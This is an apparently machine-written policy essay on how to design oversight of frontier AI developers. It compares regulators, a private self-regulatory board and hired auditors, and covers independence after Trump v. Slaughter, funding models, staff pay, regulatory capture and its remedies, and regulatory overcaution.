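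A private auditor would refuse to certify the model. If certification were compulsory, a developer that could choose its auditor might hire another and still release on time. Under a voluntary scheme like SB 813, the developer could release the model without a certificate and give up the legal protection. The licensed verifiers in California's November proposal would at least have to send their full findings to the state.

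The times in this table are illustrative.

| | Regulator and institute | Thomas's SRO | Auditor chosen by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Regulator | SRO staff, then an adjudicator if talks fail | Auditor |
| Time to a first result | About 10 days | Weeks if settled, months if contested | About two weeks for a second opinion |
| If the developer still disagrees | Goes to a court or tribunal | Appeals to the board, the agency, then a court | Hires another auditor |
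| If an outsider thinks the model is unsafe | May seek judicial review | Can complain to the agency | Can complain to the licensing body |

The regulator is the best option here, mainly because an outsider has some chance of challenging a decision to go ahead. But its advantage depends on the ten days. A regulator with a long backlog could easily be slower than an SRO that settles.

If hospitals were already using the model when the testers reported, the designs would differ much less. An auditor could withdraw its certificate but could not switch the model off. Thomas's SRO would have to ask its supervising agency to suspend the model. In each case a public official would have to decide quickly whether 6 break-ins out of 50 justified cutting off the hospitals' access, and then defend the decision before a judge. An agency that had left the testing to others for years might have nobody able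 to make and defend that decision.

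## Independence, funding, staff and capture

An official deciding whether to cut off a hospital's AI model may face pressure from a minister who has spent months courting the developer as an investor. The developer may also be the official's most likely next employer. Patients have much less influence over the decision than the minister or the developer.

A body is independent of ministers if politicians can't dictate its decision in a particular case or dismiss the people who made it. It is independent of industry if developers can't influence it with money, jobs or favours. It is accountable to the public if it has to explain its decisions and courts or elected politicians can correct its mistakes.

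An oversight body's independence from government conflicts with its accountability to voters and its independence from industry. Officials whom ministers can't dismiss are also harder for voters to remove. A regulator funded by developers' fees avoids the annual fight over its budget but depends on the companies it regulates.

Britain's competition regulator shows how easily a regulator's independence from both government and industry can fail. In January 2025 ministers pushed out its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, about halfway through his five-year term because they thought the regulator was doing too little for economic growth. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had previously run Amazon's British business. Ministers could reasonably say that voters had elected them to raise growth, but other regulators would have learned from Bokkerink's removal that annoying large companies was risky.

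### Terms, dismissal and published reasons

A fixed term lets an official outlast the minister who made the appointment. Staggered terms end at different times, so no government can replace a whole board at once. If a five-member board has five-year terms and one ends each year, a president could replace four members in a four-year term. With ten-year terms, one ending every two years, a president would normally get only two appointments. But an engineer who joined in 2027 would still be judging models in 2036, perhaps with badly outdated knowledge.

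Fixed terms give little protection if a politician can end them early, so many laws allow dismissal only for a listed cause such as neglect of duty. A regulator that must publish its reasons will also find it harder to do a minister a favour, because outsiders can attack the justification. Regular reports let legislators ask why a promised inspection never happened. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal to expand the American testing centre, recommends annual reports to Congress and an outside review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) after three years.

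European law protects the AI Office's independence only indirectly. The EU treaties bar members of the European Commission from taking instructions from national governments, but the Office's staff answer to those commissioners, who are also trying to attract AI investment to Europe.

### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

For 90 years American law let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had five members with seven-year terms, whom the president could dismiss early only for poor performance or misconduct. President Trump fired its two Democratic members in March 2025, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could do so.

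The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. It held that executive power includes making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing on the government's behalf. An AI regulator that set safety standards, issued stop orders and sought fines would do all three, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes that the dissent listed the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose protections against dismissal are now in doubt.

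Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result on democratic grounds, writing that when officials use power badly, the people should know whom to blame and whom to fire. He also argued that shielding officials from the president often makes them more obedient to Congress. His argument is a serious one when applied to AI, where a mistaken shutdown could affect millions of people. But Congress may now hesitate to create a strong stop power, since every future president would control it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that both the dissent and a concurring justice, Neil Gorsuch, suggested Congress might never have given agencies such broad authority without protection from dismissal.

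Congress couldn't avoid the ruling by giving AI oversight to the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept the Fed governors' protection from removal because of the long tradition of independent monetary policy. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026), the Court added that Congress may not give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Testing AI models for biological weapons risks is far removed from monetary policy.

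A testing institute might be more independent of the president than a regulator. The Court distinguished enforcement from "investigative and informative" work, which officials may do to help Congress legislate. The head of the GAO, for example, has a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them unilaterally. Congress could give an AI institute similar protection if it only tested models and published its findings, although a court might treat the power to punish companies for refusing access as executive. The United States therefore has an extra reason to separate testing from enforcement, because Congress could then protect the people who produce the evidence from being fired by the president, even if it couldn't protect those who make enforcement decisions.

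The Congressional Research Service lists other tools that Congress still has. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee, and the law can require a quorum or a supermajority vote before an agency acts. But quorum and supermajority rules can backfire. If a five-member AI commission needs four votes to issue a stop order, a president who opposes AI regulation could block all such orders by firing the two members from the other party. It would be safer to require a supermajority to lift a stop order rather than to issue one, as long as orders still expired unless a judge extended them.

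### Can a private board restore independence?

Thomas argues that his proposed industry body would restore some of the independence from the president that regulators lost under *Slaughter*. Its governors would work for a private non-profit, so the president could not dismiss them. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

Some court decisions support him. In a case that predates *Slaughter*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia thought a challenge to how FINRA's officials are appointed and removed would probably fail, because the government doesn't control FINRA. A federal appeals court similarly held that directors of the private horse racing regulator are not government officers, according to the Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*. Cato thinks the court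 asked the wrong question, because someone who issues binding federal rules exercises government power, whatever the legal form of their employer.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on government power, goes further and argues that FINRA is unconstitutional. Corso's *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (October 2026) reports that a broker has asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through its own disciplinary process. Appeals courts already disagree about the horse racing body, which has enforcement powers much like those an AI body would need. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* explains that one court upheld it in December 2025, while another struck it down in June 2026 because of its powers to issue subpoenas, search, suspend and fine.

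Government involvement in choosing a board's members helps guard against industry control, but it also makes the board look a little more like part of the government. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, is legally a private corporation, but the SEC appoints its members. In 2010, the Supreme Court struck down their special protection from dismissal. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication* treats the PCAOB as partly a federal agency and FINRA as more autonomous. Thomas suggests that the supervising agency, which could veto candidates, might also help choose the first independent governors.

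Even if judges accept the board, it will be only partly independent. A president who wants a weaker rule on isolating AI agents during tests can't fire the governors, but he can fire the head of the supervising agency and appoint someone who will rewrite the rule or reject the body's budget. The horse racing regulator already needs the FTC to approve its budget, and the FTC approved the 2026 budget by two votes to none. After Trump's dismissals, the FTC was down to two members, both from his party.

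A private board offers better protection if the president wants to punish a developer he dislikes, because the board's own staff would have to bring the case. The supervising agency could still act directly, but it would have to do so openly and defend itself in court. The board would therefore protect modestly against political revenge and only weakly against political leniency. As Cato Institute (2026) notes, the underlying problem is that closer government supervision makes a private regulator easier to defend in court but brings back the delays the regulator was supposed to avoid.

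### Who pays the regulator

Whoever controls a regulator's income can influence its decisions without mentioning a specific case. The table compares three ways to fund a hypothetical body that needs $150 million a year, assuming six frontier developers and annual cloud sales of $200 billion in AI computing.

| | Annual appropriation | Fees on developers | Levy on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Six developers, $25 million each on average | Cloud companies and their customers, at 0.075 per cent of sales |
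| Who gains leverage | Legislators and ministers | Developers, above all the largest | Large cloud companies |
| When the money could run short | After a political quarrel | When a developer fails or leaves | When spending on computing falls |

Annual budget votes keep a regulator accountable, but a legislator with a data centre in their district can threaten its funding after an unwelcome inspection. Fees on developers remove this threat and make the industry pay for its own oversight. If the fees rose with revenue, however, one developer might pay 40 per cent of the total, and the regulator would have to worry about paying its staff if it closed that developer down. The law can reduce this worry by making the fees compulsory, setting them by formula and requiring a reserve.

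Thomas prefers a levy on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set in the statute. He expects it to spread the cost across everyone who uses AI in the United States, including users of foreign and open-weight models, and so reduce any one developer's influence over the regulator. The levy would spread the cost less widely than he hopes, because Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models. It would also make a weather forecaster pay for tests of models it never uses, and it would raise more money when developers trained more. A regulator shouldn't have even a small financial interest in faster training, so any extra income should go to the reserve.

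Protected funding doesn't secure an agency's budget if its head refuses to take the money. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, a Trump appointee, declined to request its next payment.

### Budgets and pay

The American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to an Associated Press report of 30 November 2026 carried by WSOC-TV. This implies a British budget of about $80 million. The Federation of American Scientists also put the American centre's budget at $10 million in mid-2025, so the budget does not seem to have grown since then, even as models have become more dangerous.

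AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but many of them worked on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of AI law. Unlike an independent agency, the Office has no separate budget. The Commission pays its staff and finances much of its other work through a wider digital programme.

Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that price, the American centre's entire budget would pay for ten engineers, and AISI's would pay for 80. The teams of 15 to 20 people per company described earlier would cost $90 million to $120 million a year for six developers if every member cost that much.

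The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would give the centre $67 million to $155 million a year and 80 to 150 technical staff. At $1 million each, those staff alone would cost $80 million to $150 million, so the plan works only if most of them accept far less. Some would, since AISI has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind while advertising technical jobs at up to about £145,000. People may take a pay cut for public service or for the chance to see several companies' models. But a regulator that relies on these motives may struggle to keep staff once they have children or a mortgage, and it needs at least a few people with enough expertise to challenge the companies.

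### Evidence of capture

Capture can be material or cultural. In material capture, an official treats a company leniently in the hope of a job, money or some other benefit. In cultural capture, officials come to share the outlook of a company's staff, often because they admire them and talk to them every day. Cultural capture is harder to detect because the official can be honest.

The best evidence, which comes from banking, doesn't support the simple theory that officials trade leniency for jobs. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used public CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators, and found that more of them left when enforcement was intense. If they were trading leniency for jobs, more should have moved to banks when enforcement was light. Banks seem to have wanted people who understood the rules, though this could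 also tempt officials to make the rules complicated. Career data can't rule out favours in individual cases.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared how federal and state supervisors applied the same rules to certain American banks, which the two took turns examining on a schedule set by law. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. Banks were more likely to fail where state supervisors were more lenient. The study found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the leniency. State officials gave more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. An AI regulator in a country with one celebrated developer could easily become too lenient in the same way.

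There is less statistical evidence on nuclear power. Jonathan Feinstein's *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) analysed more than 1,000 inspections of 17 plants with a method that allowed for violations the inspectors had missed. He found that some inspectors detected far more violations than others, so a plant's record depends partly on who inspects it, though this doesn't prove capture.

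In late 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the power and good reason to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but it waited. Its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for an inspection by the end of the year, then agreed to let it run until February. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that officials had delayed largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown. The commission's chairman disputed this.

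### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies for capture make a regulator less expert, at least for a while. Wills suggests moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years. If an official needs a year to understand a company, this wastes a fifth of their time, and moving them every two years would waste half. Rotation is also a problem when there are only six companies, because an official who moves from one developer to its closest rival brings knowledge of unpublished methods. Strict confidentiality rules help, but they can't make the official forget those methods.

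A cooling-off period makes officials wait before joining a company they oversaw. American law requires senior bank examiners to wait one year, and Wills suggests several years for AI. An engineer who earns $200,000 in government and could earn $1 million in industry would lose up to five years of government pay by waiting one year, so many good candidates would never apply. The banking evidence gives little support to the idea that officials treat companies leniently in exchange for jobs, so a one-year ban limited to companies the official supervised seems enough. The regulator could keep paying the official during the ban.

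The comparison of state and federal examiners suggests that a second team, which could repeat a sample of the first team's work, is especially valuable. But five reviewers for each of six developers would mean 30 more experts in a field that has too few. A small regulator could manage with fewer reviewers if they checked only decisions to let a risky model go ahead, where leniency does the most harm.

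Public-interest members of an oversight body, such as a doctor or a civil liberties lawyer, can question assumptions that engineers share. They may ask why nobody warned hospitals about a risk, but they usually can't judge the quality of a test and will depend on the staff to explain it. Having their own technical adviser would make them harder to mislead. The law should also bar them from holding shares in developers, since they would otherwise be independent in name only.

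### Excessive caution and political punishment

A regulator can also fail by blocking too much. Officials get the blame for a disaster they allowed, but seldom for a useful medical model that reached patients a year late. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. High building costs and weak demand explain much of this, but Congress thought the agency was partly responsible and in 2024 ordered it to rewrite its mission statement so that safety rules would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

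Close supervision doesn't have to hold an industry back. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar American banks, some of which received more attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their supervisory district. The closely watched banks took less risk but did not grow more slowly or earn less. However, banking is a mature industry, and a few months' delay probably matters more to an AI developer than to a bank.

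Political control can make a regulator too strict with one company and too soft with another. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a gun rights group to pursue a claim that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its views. An AI regulator could quietly punish a company that criticized the government by asking for an extra test before every release. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". After *Slaughter*, the heads of an American AI regulator would have to worry about displeasing such a president with every decision.

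A law could make this kind of favouritism harder by requiring the regulator to apply the same published test to every developer. When it stopped one model, it would have to explain in writing why comparable models could stay on sale. In the Fable 5 case, the government would have had to explain this because Anthropic claimed that much weaker models could do the same thing. The regulator could also publish how long each review took and record any contact from ministers about a particular company.

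Courts remain the main protection, but only if they act quickly. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes how FINRA penalised a broker, Frank Black, after a four-year investigation. He then waited four years for the SEC to decide his appeal, and another two while FINRA and the SEC reconsidered part of it. The group is supporting Black in court, so its account is one-sided, but if an AI developer faced similar delays, its model would be obsolete long before a judge heard the case.
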